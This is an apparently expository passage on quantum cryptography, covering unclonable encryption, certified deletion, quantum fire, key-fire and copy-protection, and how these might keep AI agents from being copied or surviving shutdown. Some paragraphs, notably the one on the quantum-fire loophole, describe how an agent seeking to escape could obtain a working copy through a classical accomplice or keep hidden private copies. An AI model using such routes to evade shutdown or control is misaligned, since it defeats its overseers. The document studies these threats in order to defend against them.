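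In Dai's merger, when one agent shuts down, its counterpart wants to know that the agent cannot come back. Unclonable encryption does not establish this, because the agent could still hold the one ciphertext that works. Certified deletion is the closer match because the counterpart needs proof that the agent no longer has the ciphertext.

Unclonable encryption would help if the agent's encrypted state were handed over instead. Suppose a trusted maker encrypted the agent, a data centre stored the ciphertext, and the counterpart then received it. If the counterpart can reliably decrypt what it received, the data centre cannot also have kept a readable copy, and nobody has to issue a certificate. But the counterpart can then read the agent, which the agent may not want. The maker can also prepare a second ciphertext at any time.

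### Recovering a whole message

Broadbent and Lord first asked how often both readers can recover an entire random message of n bits. Their scheme writes each bit, after adding a random key bit, into a BB84 state. Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026), in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, give the limit they proved as

(cos²(π/8))ⁿ ≈ 0.854ⁿ.

For n = 10 this is about 0.21, and for n = 100 about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. A blind guess would succeed with probability about 0.001 for 10 bits and 10⁻³⁰ for 100 bits, so the pirate greatly improves the readers' chances, but they remain negligible for long messages.

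The pirate can reach this limit by making the halfway measurement on every qubit and giving both readers the same results. Each result is right about 85% of the time, and both readers get the whole message exactly when all n results are right, which has probability 0.854ⁿ.

This attack also shows how little the limit guarantees. Bob and Charlie almost never recover all of a 100-bit message, but they typically both know the same 85 bits. If the message contains redundancy, as most text and computer files do, that could be enough for both of them to reconstruct it. The limit applies to messages drawn uniformly at random, and an agent's code and memory are far from uniformly random.

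### Why a single bit was harder to hide

A stronger definition, *unclonable indistinguishability*, removes this weakness. The cheats choose two messages, the maker encrypts one at random, and both readers must say which one it was. They can always win half the time, for instance if the pirate forwards the ciphertext to Bob and Charlie guesses. A scheme is secure if no strategy wins with probability noticeably above ½. The basic case is a one-bit message.

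For years nobody could build such a scheme without idealised components or decryption keys that were quantum states. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (Botteron, July 2025) still called the feasibility of unclonable encryption "a key open problem".

The obvious approach, reusing the masking trick from certified deletion, does not become more secure as qubits are added. The maker picks n BB84 states at random, subject to the XOR of their bits being the message. A pirate who uses the halfway measurement on each qubit gains almost nothing, because a single wrong bit flips the XOR. But Andrea Coladangelo, Qipeng Liu and Ziyi Xie found another attack that wins with probability cos²(π/8), about 0.854, for every n. *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, 2026) gives another proof that no attack can do better.

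The pirate can reach 0.854 by measuring all the qubits jointly, in a suitable basis of entangled states, and telling both readers the result. With two or more qubits, the result gives no information about the bit in any single qubit. But once the readers learn the list of bases, they can use the result to predict the XOR of all the bits correctly about 85% of the time, whatever the list is. Adding qubits doesn't help against this attack, because the pirate never tries to learn the bits one by one.

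Even for schemes that might be secure, there was an obstacle to proving it. Suppose the pirate tosses a coin and forwards the ciphertext to Bob on heads and to Charlie on tails. Whoever receives it is always right and the other guesses, so each reader is right with probability ¾. Both are right only half the time, which is no better than always sending the ciphertext to Bob and having Charlie guess. But a proof based only on each reader's separate probability of being right cannot rule out a limit as high as ¾, because this worthless attack reaches that figure for each reader. Botteron and colleagues call this the "curse of the 3/4" and report that earlier versions of some papers in the field relied on this kind of argument.

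Earlier work had also shown that the encryption must be randomized, because cheaters keep a noticeable advantage if a given key and message always produce the same pure quantum state.

### The results of 2026

*The uncloneable bit exists* (Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf, March 2026) proves, without any computational assumption, that a secure scheme exists. The maker puts the message in one qubit, fills n − 1 others with random bits, and applies a random quantum operation to all n qubits. The key identifies the operation. The cheats win with probability at most ½ plus a term proportional to 2^(−n/8).

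Earlier methods dealt with one reader at a time and failed against the quantum counterparts of the coin-tossing pirate, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues call "devious states". Bhattacharyya and colleagues' proof analyses both readers together. However, the maker draws her operation from all possible operations on n qubits, and a typical one takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, so nobody could run the scheme at a useful size. Bhattacharyya and Culf had earlier shown that an efficient version is secure in a weaker sense, with the attacker's advantage shrinking only about as fast as 1/n.

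In July 2026 Ananth and colleagues removed the drawback with a scheme that prepares and measures one qubit at a time. It uses the four *Pauli* operators, I, X, Y and Z. Z stands for a measurement in the computational basis and X for one in the Hadamard basis. Y stands for a measurement in a third basis, made of the states (|0⟩ + i|1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − i|1⟩)/√2, which is incompatible with the other two. The operator I means that the qubit is ignored.

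- **Key.** The maker picks one of the four letters at random for each of the n qubits, excluding the string that is all I. This leaves 4ⁿ − 1 possible keys, each of which takes 2n bits to write down.
- **Encryption.** She picks a random bit for every qubit, subject to the XOR of the bits at the X, Y and Z positions being the message. She writes each of those bits into its qubit in the basis that the key gives, and writes the leftover bits into the I qubits in the computational basis.
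- **Decryption.** The reader measures the X, Y and Z qubits in their bases and takes the XOR of the results.

Here is a message bit of 1, encrypted in four qubits.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key letter | X | I | Z | Y |
| Bit written | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Counts towards the message | yes | no | yes | yes |

The reader computes 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. In quantum mechanics, the string of letters is a single operator P with two possible values, +1 and −1. The ciphertext is a random state on which P has the value (−1)ᵐ, where m is the message.

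Ananth and colleagues prove that both readers recover the bit with probability at most

½ + ½ √(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1)).

For one qubit this is about 0.91, which offers hardly any protection. For 10 qubits it is 0.516, and for 50 qubits it exceeds ½ by about 1.5 in 100 million. Reducing the advantage to 2⁻¹²⁸ takes 254 qubits. The proof holds against adversaries with unlimited computing power. Broadbent, Culf and Denis Rochette had already shown that no scheme with n-qubit ciphertexts and perfect decryption can beat this limit by more than a constant factor.

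### Why more keys defeat the attack

The BB84 version and the July scheme differ mainly in the number of keys. BB84 states allow two choices per qubit and so 2ⁿ keys, while the July scheme has nearly 4ⁿ. This difference matters when a pirate measures the ciphertext and tells both readers the result. The result is useful for a given key if it corresponds to a quantum state on which that key's operator has a predictable value. If predictability is scored from 0 (a coin toss) to 1 (certain), the squares of the scores over all 4ⁿ Pauli strings add up to at most 2ⁿ for any state of n qubits.

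In the attack on the BB84 version, every one of the 2ⁿ keys has a score of 1/√2. The squares of the scores add up to 2ⁿ/2, which is within the total allowed to the pirate. With nearly 4ⁿ keys, the same allowed total is divided among many more scores, so the average score is at most 2^(−n/2). This already proves the theorem's bound for every pirate who passes on only ordinary information.

Most of the proof deals with pirates who give the readers entangled quantum systems and let them wait for the key. Let *b* be twice Bob's probability of being right, minus 1, let *c* be the same for Charlie, and let *d* be twice the probability that they disagree. Then

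probability that both are right = ½ + ¼(b + c − d).

For the coin-tossing pirate, b and c are both ½ and d is 1, so this comes to ½, as it should. Arguments about separate readers leave out the disagreement term.

In the proof, b, c and d become quantum operators. Ananth and colleagues first show that the product of the operators for b and c is tiny, at most 2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1) in size, because the contributions from different Pauli strings cancel. They then have to turn a limit on a product into a limit on a sum. For ordinary numbers,

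(b + c)² = (b − c)² + 4bc.

The last term is tiny. The difference b − c can be large only if one reader is often right when the other is wrong, which means they often disagree. The operator version of the identity gives more weight to cases of low disagreement, with the weights chosen so that the (b − c)² term cancels against the penalty for disagreement. This leaves the limit on the product, whose square root appears in the theorem.

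### How far to trust the proof

The July paper merges two independent papers, one by Ananth and Sahai and one by Ragavan, that used slightly different sets of keys. The human authors chose the question. According to their statement on AI use, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the construction and the proof in long, separate conversations with them. The authors then checked and rewrote the drafts. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to write a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, and released the code. The Lean version covers correct decryption and the security limit, but not the scheme's efficiency or its applications. One application removes an assumption from a construction of copy-protected programs.

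A machine-checked proof is very valuable here because people in the field had already built on a flawed argument, though a human still has to confirm that the Lean definitions describe the right game. In *Statistically secure uncloneable encryption of arbitrary messages*, Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf (2026) also gave a shorter and slightly more general proof of the same limit, and noted that they worked without AI tools. The result is therefore unlikely to be wrong.

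### Longer messages

Encrypting a long message one bit at a time is not guaranteed to keep it safe, because the game tests both readers on the whole message. In the same July paper, Bhattacharyya and colleagues solved this by returning to the March design with a smaller set of operations. The maker puts an m-bit message in m qubits, adds n − m random qubits, and applies a random *Clifford* operation. Clifford operations turn every Pauli string into another Pauli string, up to a sign, and a quantum computer can perform them efficiently.

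They show that telling two m-bit messages apart in an n-qubit ciphertext is no easier than learning a single bit from n − m + 1 qubits. Security therefore depends only on the number of random qubits, so a longer message doesn't need more of them. With 253 extra qubits, the cheats' advantage is at most 2⁻¹²⁸ whether the message has ten bits or a million.

The keys are much less compact. Writing down a Clifford operation on n qubits takes about 2n² bits, so the key for a million-bit message would fill roughly 250 gigabytes, and the maker can use it only once. Unclonable encryption with a reusable key has to rely on computational assumptions.

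In August Coladangelo, Liu and Xie showed that BB84 states can work after all. The maker takes the XOR of the bits encoded in a random subset of the qubits and reveals the subset along with the key. The joint measurement that broke the earlier version predicts only the XOR of all the bits, so it no longer helps an attacker. The scheme needs only the two bases of ordinary quantum key distribution.

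### States that can be copied but not sent as ordinary bits

Everything so far has relied on states that nobody can copy. A related theorem, *no-telegraphing*, says that nobody can convert an unknown quantum state into a string of ordinary bits from which someone else could rebuild it. (Quantum teleportation avoids this restriction by using entanglement that the two parties shared beforehand.)

In principle, the restrictions on copying a quantum state and on writing it down as a string are equivalent. Anyone who could write the state down could rebuild it twice from the same string, and anyone who could copy it could make enough copies to work out its description by measuring them. But the number of copies needed grows exponentially with the number of qubits, so this isn't practical for large states. A realistic quantum computer might therefore be able to copy some states easily but not turn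 them into bits.

In *A Computational Separation Between Quantum No-cloning and No-telegraphing* (2023), Barak Nehoran and Mark Zhandry gave the first example of quantum states that can be copied efficiently but cannot be efficiently sent as classical information. Such states are now called *quantum fire*, because a flame can light another flame but can't be rebuilt from its ashes. Nehoran and Zhandry suggested using them to stop intruders from sending stolen keys out of a computer. Their proof relied on an oracle that did the copying itself.

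*Public-Key Quantum Fire and Key-Fire From Classical Oracles* (Çakan, Goyal and Shmueli, 2025) proves the security of a version that needs only an oracle for an ordinary function. It also introduces *key-fire*, a copyable quantum state that lets its holder run a function, such as signing or decrypting messages. No string that the holder extracts from the state, however long, helps anyone else run the function, even if the two exchange ordinary messages for many rounds. The function must be *unlearnable*, meaning that nobody can efficiently work out its full description from its inputs and outputs.

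An agent held as key-fire could copy itself freely onto any quantum computer it could reach through a quantum link, but it could not leave over a classical network. Condition (b), that nobody made a second working state, therefore fails completely, but key-fire does limit where the copies can be. A verifier would only have to account for quantum memories that had a quantum connection to the original or that somebody carried away, whereas with ordinary data she would have to account for every memory the agent could ever have written to over a network. If the agent had always run in one guarded building with no quantum link to the outside, she could destroy every quantum memory inside it.

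This works only if no ordinary version of the agent survives from before its conversion, because that version could be sent over any network. It also depends on a proof that had to be repaired. *Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model* (Casper, Nehoran and Sattath, 2026) reports that one of the claims behind the construction of Çakan and colleagues was false, and that Shmueli and three other researchers repaired it by changing the oracle. Çakan and colleagues suggest that obfuscated code could replace the oracle in practice, but Casper and colleagues doubt this because the repaired claim concerns a property that makes sense only for an oracle.

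Casper and colleagues built the first quantum fire with a proof in the plain model. They used *one-shot signatures*, in which a quantum signing key can sign only one message and a public key is used to check the signature. The flame is a signing key, and its public key serves as a serial number. To copy the flame, the holder generates two new signing keys and uses the old one to sign their public keys. This uses up the old key, but each new key is a valid flame when combined with the chain of signatures leading back to the serial number.

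If a string of bits were enough to rebuild a flame, the receiver could rebuild it from that string repeatedly. The scheme limits the number of generations of copies, so the family tree has a limited number of end points, and eventually two rebuilt flames would share one. They would be two working signing keys with the same public key and could sign two different messages, which one-shot signatures rule out.

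The same construction has a loophole, which Casper and colleagues use in a different application. An accomplice with a quantum computer generates a new signing key and sends its public key to the holder over a classical channel. The holder signs it and sends back the chain of signatures, which gives the accomplice a valid flame even though no quantum state passed between them. The accomplice must be able to reply, since a recording of the outgoing messages would be useless. An agent that wanted to escape could look for such a partner. Passing a validity check is also all this fire can do. Only key-fire would let an agent run and copy itself locally while keeping it off classical networks, and the proof for key-fire still needs an oracle.

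## Copy-protection of programs that can be run but not duplicated

Key-fire lets its holder copy a program but not send it over a classical network. *Copy-protection* is stricter and prevents the holder from copying the program at all. The maker encodes the program as a quantum state that the holder can run on any input, any number of times, but cannot turn into two working programs. This suits agents better than certified deletion or unclonable encryption, which protect a message only until somebody decrypts it, because an encrypted agent has to be decrypted to run.

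Scott Aaronson introduced quantum copy-protection in 2009. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, Aaronson (2011) asked whether a quantum state could let its owner compute a function without letting her prepare more states that compute it. One of his examples is a program that checks passwords. The owner could neither find the password by examining the program nor make a second program that recognises it.

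### The piracy game

The security definition resembles the cloning game for unclonable encryption, with a program in place of the ciphertext.

1. The maker picks a function *f* at random from some family, such as the decryption functions of an encryption scheme, and gives the pirate a program state for *f*.
2. The pirate turns the state into two quantum systems, which may be entangled, and sends one to Bob and the other to Charlie.
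3. Bob and Charlie, who cannot communicate, each receive a challenge input and give an answer.
4. The cheats win if both answers are right.

The pirate can always send the program to Bob and let Charlie guess. A scheme is secure if no efficient pirate does noticeably better than that. For a function with one-bit answers that look random, the limit is ½ plus a negligible amount. *Classical Oracle Separation of QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy and Quantum Cryptography* (2026) sets this bound for pseudorandom functions, whose outputs an efficient observer cannot tell from random ones. If the answers are 128 bits long, Charlie guesses correctly with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the pirate almost never succeeds.

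In Dai's merger, an agent in this form could hand its program state to its counterpart, who would test it on some challenge inputs. If the state reliably produces correct answers, the agent cannot also have kept a working copy, as condition (b) requires. This guarantee does not apply to an agent that has an ordinary description of its own program, since anyone with the description can encode it again.

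The game covers only efficient pirates because copy-protection, like publicly checkable money, always needs a computational assumption.

### Why an unclonable state is not enough

The no-cloning theorem prevents a pirate from making two identical copies of the program state, but he only needs two states that compute *f*, and neither has to resemble the original.

*Secure Software Leasing* (Ananth and La Placa, 2020) gives a simple example of a design that fails to prevent copying. The maker hands over the program's ordinary code together with a random quantum state, but the procedure for running the program ignores the state. Nobody can clone the whole package, but a pirate can throw away the quantum state and copy the code. Checking the state before running the code would not help, because a pirate who has the code can remove the check, so the calculation itself has to depend on the quantum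 state.

Wiesner's banknote states are unclonable but would be a poor choice for copy-protection, because a holder can run the program on an input whose answer he knows and see whether it still works. Repeated checks of this kind let a forger learn the states of Wiesner's notes when the bank kept returning them. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (Behera, Cakan and Goyal, 2026) rules out BB84 states for copy-protection on these grounds. Most constructions instead use subspace states or coset states, which remain hard to copy even for someone who can test them.

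### Running a program without using it up

A quantum program state can survive repeated runs even though measurement generally disturbs quantum states, because the disturbance depends on how uncertain the result was beforehand. For example, measuring |0⟩ in the computational basis leaves it unchanged because the result is certain, while the same measurement destroys |+⟩, which gives 0 or 1 with equal probability.

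Aaronson's "almost as good as new" lemma, also called the gentle measurement lemma, covers the cases in between. If a measurement gives one particular result with probability 1 − ε, the holder can afterwards recover a state within distance √ε of the original. This distance is the most the disturbance could change the probability of any later measurement result.

To run a program, the holder carries out the whole calculation without measuring anything and writes the answer into a spare register. He measures only that register, then runs the calculation backwards. If the answer was certain, the register already had a definite value, so the program state returns exactly to its original form. If each answer is wrong with probability 10⁻²⁰, each run disturbs the state by at most 10⁻¹⁰, and a million runs disturb it by at most 10⁻⁴.

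The method works only if each input has one nearly certain answer. An agent that makes random choices would therefore have to receive its random numbers as part of the input.

### Learnable functions cannot be protected

Because a copy-protected program can be run repeatedly, it also has a limit that no scheme can remove. As Aaronson pointed out, copy-protection provably fails for any function that can be learned from its inputs and outputs. Key-fire has the same limit.

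Suppose an efficient procedure can work out a full description of *f* by querying it on *q* chosen inputs. The pirate runs this procedure, using his program state to compute each output. These computations disturb the state by at most q√ε in total, which is tiny, so the outputs are almost certainly all correct and the procedure produces the description. The description is ordinary data, so he gives copies to Bob and Charlie, who both answer every challenge correctly. The proof assumes nothing about the scheme except that the program works and its holder can run it repeatedly.

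For example, suppose *f* takes 1,000 bits and returns the XOR of a secret selection of them. The pirate can learn *f* completely by running it on the 1,000 inputs that contain a single 1, because each output shows whether the corresponding bit is in the selection. It is much harder to say whether an agent's behaviour is learnable in this sense.

Aaronson also showed that learnability is the only obstacle to copy-protection if everyone has access to a suitable *quantum oracle*, a black box that performs a quantum operation. Such a box is very hard to replace with anything real. In *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection*, Aaronson, Liu and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion with *classical oracles*, which compute ordinary functions but accept queries in superposition. A maker could try to replace these oracles with obfuscated code.

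### A subspace state with two oracles

The maker chooses a secret subspace *A* of the n-bit strings, with dimension n/2, and gives the holder the subspace state |A⟩. She also chooses a random function *H* to mask the values of *f*, and sets up two oracles:

- The *mask oracle* takes an input *x* and a string *v*. It returns H(x) if v is in A, and an error otherwise.
- The *value oracle* takes *x* and a string *w*. It returns f(x) ⊕ H(x) if w is in A⊥, the orthogonal complement of A, and an error otherwise.

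Each output alone looks random, and the XOR of the two is f(x). Both oracles reject the all-zero string because it belongs to every subspace, so anyone could otherwise use it to obtain both outputs.

Here is a toy version with four-bit strings. Let A be the subspace spanned by 1000 and 0100, so that

A = {0000, 1000, 0100, 1100} and A⊥ = {0000, 0010, 0001, 0011}.

The program state is

|A⟩ = ½(|0000⟩ + |1000⟩ + |0100⟩ + |1100⟩).

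Suppose that for some input x, f(x) = 0 and H(x) = 1. For the moment, let the oracles accept 0000 too. The holder sends x and the state |A⟩ to the mask oracle. All four strings in the superposition are in A, so the oracle returns 1 for each. The holder reads the 1 without learning which string produced it, so the superposition survives.

He then applies a Hadamard operation to each qubit, which exchanges the computational and Hadamard bases. This turns |A⟩ into

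|A⊥⟩ = ½(|0000⟩ + |0010⟩ + |0001⟩ + |0011⟩).

He sends this state to the value oracle, which returns 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 for all four strings. The XOR of the two answers is 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, the correct value of f(x). He then applies the Hadamard operations again to restore |A⟩, which he can use for the next input.

Rejecting 0000 would spoil the toy program, because measuring |A⟩ gives 0000 a quarter of the time. With 256 qubits, that probability falls to 2⁻¹²⁸, so the rule has a negligible effect. The toy program is also unrealistic because its state, |+⟩|+⟩|0⟩|0⟩, is a row of BB84 states, whereas a large random subspace almost always gives a heavily entangled state.

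Suppose a pirate tries to turn the state into ordinary data. He measures |A⟩ in the computational basis and gets, say, 1100. He can copy this string and use it with the mask oracle as often as he likes. But his qubits are now in the state |1100⟩, and measuring them in the Hadamard basis gives each of the 16 four-bit strings with equal probability. The value oracle accepts only three of those strings. With 256 qubits, his chance of getting a string it accepts is about 2⁻¹²⁸.

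Shalev Ben-David and Or Sattath had already proved that any attacker with one copy of |A⟩ and black-box tests for membership in A and A⊥ needs at least about 2^(n/4) queries to find a non-zero string from each with reasonable probability. That is roughly 2⁶⁴ queries for 256 qubits and 2¹²⁸ for 512.

Aaronson and colleagues reduce piracy to this problem. Suppose Bob's program works but makes no real use of the value oracle. The mask oracle gives only random values unrelated to *f*, so Bob's program computes *f* without further access to *f*. The pirate could then have built the program by querying *f* alone, which contradicts the assumption that *f* is unlearnable. Bob's program must therefore query the value oracle with strings from A⊥. By the same reasoning, Charlie's program must query the mask oracle with strings from A. Stopping each program at a random query and measuring that query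 should give one string of each kind, which Ben-David and Sattath proved infeasible.

Bob's and Charlie's systems may be entangled, so measuring Bob's query could ruin Charlie's program in exactly the cases where Bob's measurement succeeds. Most of the technical work is showing that the cheaters cannot arrange this.

### Deciding whether a program works

Entanglement also makes it hard to define a "working" program. Let |P⟩ be the real program state and |D⟩ a dummy that outputs rubbish. A pirate can prepare a superposition of "Bob has P and Charlie has D" and "Bob has D and Charlie has P". Each of their programs, tested separately, then answers correctly half the time, although the pirate has copied nothing. If a program counted as working whenever it was right with probability ½, every scheme would count as broken.

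The opposite mistake is also possible. Take the state

√(1/3) |P⟩|P⟩ + √(2/3) |D⟩|D⟩.

Each program is right only a third of the time when tested separately, which is below the threshold of ½, even though the pirate delivers two perfect programs a third of the time.

Aaronson and colleagues solve this by using a measurement to define whether a program is "good". The measurement returns the fraction of inputs on which the program answers correctly, and a program that passes once will pass again. The two programs never both pass in the superposition of P and D, but in the other state they both pass with probability ⅓, which correctly counts as piracy under this definition.

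The definition also does not require a pirated program to reproduce *f* exactly. A message may have many valid signatures, so a pirate could produce two programs that sign every message correctly but never give the original program's signature, a difference that wouldn't matter to someone selling pirated software. The definition therefore lets the maker specify which outputs count as acceptable. An agent's maker would face the same choice, because a copy that made slightly different decisions could still pursue the same goals.

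### Unlearnable programs that still cannot be protected

Aaronson and colleagues' theorem covers every unlearnable function, but only in the oracle model. Ananth and La Placa proved that no such general result can hold in the plain model. They describe a family of programs that nobody can learn from inputs and outputs, but anyone with a working quantum version can extract the ordinary code.

Their result assumes that learning with errors is hard for quantum computers and that *quantum fully homomorphic encryption* exists. This encryption lets a computer run quantum programs on encrypted data. Known versions rely on the hardness of learning with errors and on a "circular security" assumption, roughly that it is safe to encrypt a secret key under its own public key.

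In outline, each program contains two long random strings, *a* and *b*, and behaves as follows:

- Given the all-zero input, it outputs an encryption of *a* and a "lockbox". The lockbox is an obfuscated program that releases the decryption key and the program's other secrets to anyone who supplies an encryption of *b*.
- Given *a*, it outputs *b*.
- Given anything else, it outputs zeros.

Someone who can only query the program gets the encryption of *a* but cannot read it. He has no realistic chance of guessing *a*, so he never obtains *b* or opens the lockbox.

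A pirate who has the program itself can encrypt its state and run it homomorphically on the encrypted *a* that the program gave him. This produces an encryption of *b*, although he has seen neither string. He puts this encryption into the lockbox, receives the secrets, and writes out the whole program as ordinary code. Each program in the family has only one description, so the code he obtains is almost certain in advance. He can therefore undo his steps, by the gentle measurement lemma, and still have the original program state.

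This attack works against any copy-protection scheme because it needs only a working program. The two-oracle scheme must therefore fail for some unlearnable functions when real code replaces the oracles. The programs that compute these functions are contrived, and nothing suggests that ordinary software is vulnerable to the attack. But to guarantee copy-protection in the plain model, a software maker has to show that her program has some helpful property besides being unlearnable.

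Aaronson and colleagues suggested *watermarking* as the property. A program can be watermarked if its maker can embed a mark in the code that nobody can remove without breaking the program. The contrived programs fail this test because anyone who has the marked code can recover the original. As evidence for their conjecture, they built a weaker tool called *copy detection*. The maker attaches a publicly checkable quantum banknote to the program and uses its serial number as the watermark. Two copies cannot both pass a check, since that would require either a forged banknote or an altered mark. But the code is ordinary data, so an unauthorised copy still runs for anyone who skips the check. Copy detection therefore does not help against a hidden copy of an agent that runs in private.

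### Puncturable functions in the plain model

Most plain-model results rely on *puncturing*. A function is puncturable if its maker can alter its code to hide the value at one chosen input without changing how the function works on other inputs. For example, a signing function punctured at the message *m* can sign every message except *m*, and its code does not help anyone forge a signature on *m*. Proofs use puncturing to show that anyone who could pirate the program could also compute the hidden value, which is assumed to be impossible.

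*A Modular Approach to Unclonable Cryptography* (Ananth and Behera, 2023) showed how to protect all programs that can be punctured at a random input, but its proof relied on a new conjecture about extracting information from two entangled cheating parties at once. *How to Copy-Protect All Puncturable Functionalities Without Conjectures* (Çakan and Goyal, 2025) removed the need for this conjecture. It replaced the oracles in the two-oracle scheme of 2020 with programs scrambled by indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and proved that the result protects every function that is puncturable in the cryptographic sense. The proof assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and a strong form of iO in which an efficient attacker's advantage shrinks almost exponentially.

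Until 2026, plain-model proofs for general classes of functions covered only independent challenges, which the maker draws separately for Bob and Charlie. Behera and colleagues give a practical case of identical challenges, in which a television company broadcasts one encrypted signal to all its subscribers and two people who share a pirated key both try to decrypt it. They proved that, for decryption keys, security against independent challenges does not imply security against identical ones, although many researchers had believed it did.

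In August 2026 they gave the first plain-model schemes that withstand identical challenges and use ordinary ciphertexts. The table shows what the cheaters would have to do and what each proof assumes.

| Program | What Bob and Charlie must both do | Independent challenges (Çakan and Goyal) | Identical challenges (Behera and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | Tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains | Strong iO, one-way functions | iO, one-way functions |
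| Pseudorandom function | Compute its value at the challenge input | Strong iO, one-way functions | iO, learning with errors |
| Signing key | Sign the challenge message | Strong iO, one-way functions | iO, learning with errors |
| Point function, which accepts one secret input | Tell whether the challenge is the secret input | No meaningful test | iO, learning with errors |

Independent challenges are useless for point functions because two random inputs would almost never include the secret one, so both cheats could simply answer "no". Aaronson singled out point functions in 2009 because a password checker is one. Earlier proofs for them used unnatural tests or idealised components. For example, *On the Feasibility of Unclonable Encryption, and More* (2022) treats a hash function as a random oracle. *Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* (September 2026) deals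 with another kind of function, which only the owner of a secret can reverse.

An AI agent probably isn't puncturable. If its maker removed its answer to one question, the agent would still answer many rewordings of it, and anyone could work out an acceptable answer from those. The plain-model theorems protect keys and other cryptographic functions, whose output on one input doesn't help anyone predict their output on another. They don't cover programs that give similar answers to similar inputs, as an agent usually would.

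### How one decryption key resists two readers

Behera and colleagues analyse an earlier decryption-key scheme by Fuyuki Kitagawa and Takashi Yamakawa, which uses the same two-part lock as the oracle scheme. The secret key is a coset state, which is a subspace state that the maker has shifted by a secret string *s* and given a pattern of plus and minus signs that depends on a second secret string *t*. To encrypt a bit *m*, the sender picks a random bit *r* and publishes an obfuscated program that gives m ⊕ r to anyone who supplies a string from the shifted subspace A + s, and r to anyone who supplies a string from A⊥ + t. As before, the key holder obtains both values without measuring the key, then combines them to recover *m*.

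Earlier proofs for schemes like this tried to extract a complete string from each cheat. Measuring Bob's system could spoil Charlie's, and the known ways round this worked only for independent challenges. Behera and colleagues avoid extracting strings altogether. They study a game in which the pirate splits a coset state, and Bob and Charlie then both receive the same two non-zero strings, *u* from A and *v* from A⊥. Each must name the single bit

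(u·t) ⊕ (v·s),

where the dot product of two strings is 1 if they share an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

With the toy subspace, s = 0010 and t = 1000, the coset state is

½(|0010⟩ − |1010⟩ + |0110⟩ − |1110⟩).

Let u = 1100 and v = 0010. All four strings have a 1 in the third place, so v·s = 1, and the holder can read this bit without disturbing the state. After Hadamard operations, all the strings in the state start with 10, so u·t = 1. A single holder can therefore always get the correct answer, 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

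For a coset state of *q* qubits, two separated cheats are both right with probability at most

½ + ½ √(2^q / ((2^q − 1)(2^(q−1) − 1))).

This bound is about 0.70 for the four-qubit toy example and exceeds ½ by less than 2⁻¹²⁸ for 256 qubits. It holds even if the pirate has unlimited computing power. If the pirate is given obfuscated programs that test membership in the two shifted subspaces, as in the encryption scheme, iO and one-way functions become necessary.

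The proof adapts Ananth and colleagues' July proof for unclonable encryption of a single bit. Once *u* and *v* are known, the coset state behaves like a random state on which a particular Pauli operator has a known value, which is the kind of ciphertext used in the July scheme. Behera and colleagues say discussions with ChatGPT-5.6 Sol helped them find this part of the proof.

### Best-possible copy-protection

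Ordinary software rarely comes with the guarantees that puncturing needs. Coladangelo and Gunn (2024), in *How to Use Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, give the example of video games, whose inputs and outputs almost nothing can be proved about. The same is true of an agent. To cover programs like video games, Coladangelo and Gunn looked for a method that would protect any program that can be protected at all, even if nobody can say in advance which programs those are.

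Their tool is *quantum state indistinguishability obfuscation*. Ordinary indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) scrambles code, while the quantum version scrambles a quantum state that computes a function, so that the scrambled versions of any two states computing the same function are indistinguishable. The argument that this is the best possible protection has three steps.

1. Suppose some scheme protects the program *f*. Scrambling the protected version cannot weaken it, because a pirate who received the protected version could have scrambled it himself.
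2. The protected version and the plain code compute the same function, so nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled forms apart.
3. If a pirate could copy the scrambled plain code, he could therefore also copy the scrambled protected version. Since he cannot do the latter, he cannot do the former.

The maker does not need to know what the other scheme is. The two-oracle scheme has no such guarantee when obfuscated code replaces its oracles, so it could fail to protect a program that another scheme would protect.

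Coladangelo and Gunn showed that the method protects puncturable programs. Their proof compares the scrambled program with one whose code lacks the value at the challenge input and instead contains an unclonable ciphertext of that value, with the challenge input as the decryption key. Both programs compute the same function, so the pirate cannot tell which one he has. Bob and Charlie receive the challenge input, and with it the key, only after the pirate has split the state, and unclonable encryption ensures that they cannot both decrypt the ciphertext at that point.

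In 2024 nobody had a plain-model construction of unclonable encryption. Coladangelo and Gunn avoided needing one for some programs, such as pseudorandom functions, by using a variant in which one ciphertext encrypts two messages under separate keys. For others, such as signing functions, they had to assume that full unclonable encryption exists. Ananth and colleagues' July result removes that assumption for one-bit messages, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues' later scheme handles the longer messages that the proof needs. The proof still requires the quantum obfuscator and one-way functions that give different outputs for different inputs.

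The obfuscator is the weak point, because Coladangelo and Gunn constructed one only with a quantum oracle. Their construction scrambles the program state with a random Clifford operation, and the oracle unscrambles it, runs the program and scrambles it again. They say it is unclear how anyone could replace that oracle with real code, even without a proof of security. Best-possible protection also doesn't guarantee that a particular agent can't be copied. If no scheme can protect the agent, the best possible scheme can't either, and nobody has a test for whether a given agent can be protected.

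### Many copies of one program

A company may run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so a verifier needs to know that someone who received *k* program states cannot produce *k* + 1. Aaronson's original oracle result ruled out only pirates who more than double the number of programs.

*Less is More* (2025) distinguishes two ways of issuing the copies. The maker can prepare each program state with new random choices, or issue identical copies of one state. Identical copies of a subspace state are insecure, because measuring each copy in the computational basis gives a random member of A, and a modest number of these is enough to work out the whole subspace. In the toy example, the results 1100 and 0100 suffice. With 256 qubits, measuring 138 copies reveals A with probability above 99.9%, and the pirate can then prepare as many program states as he likes.

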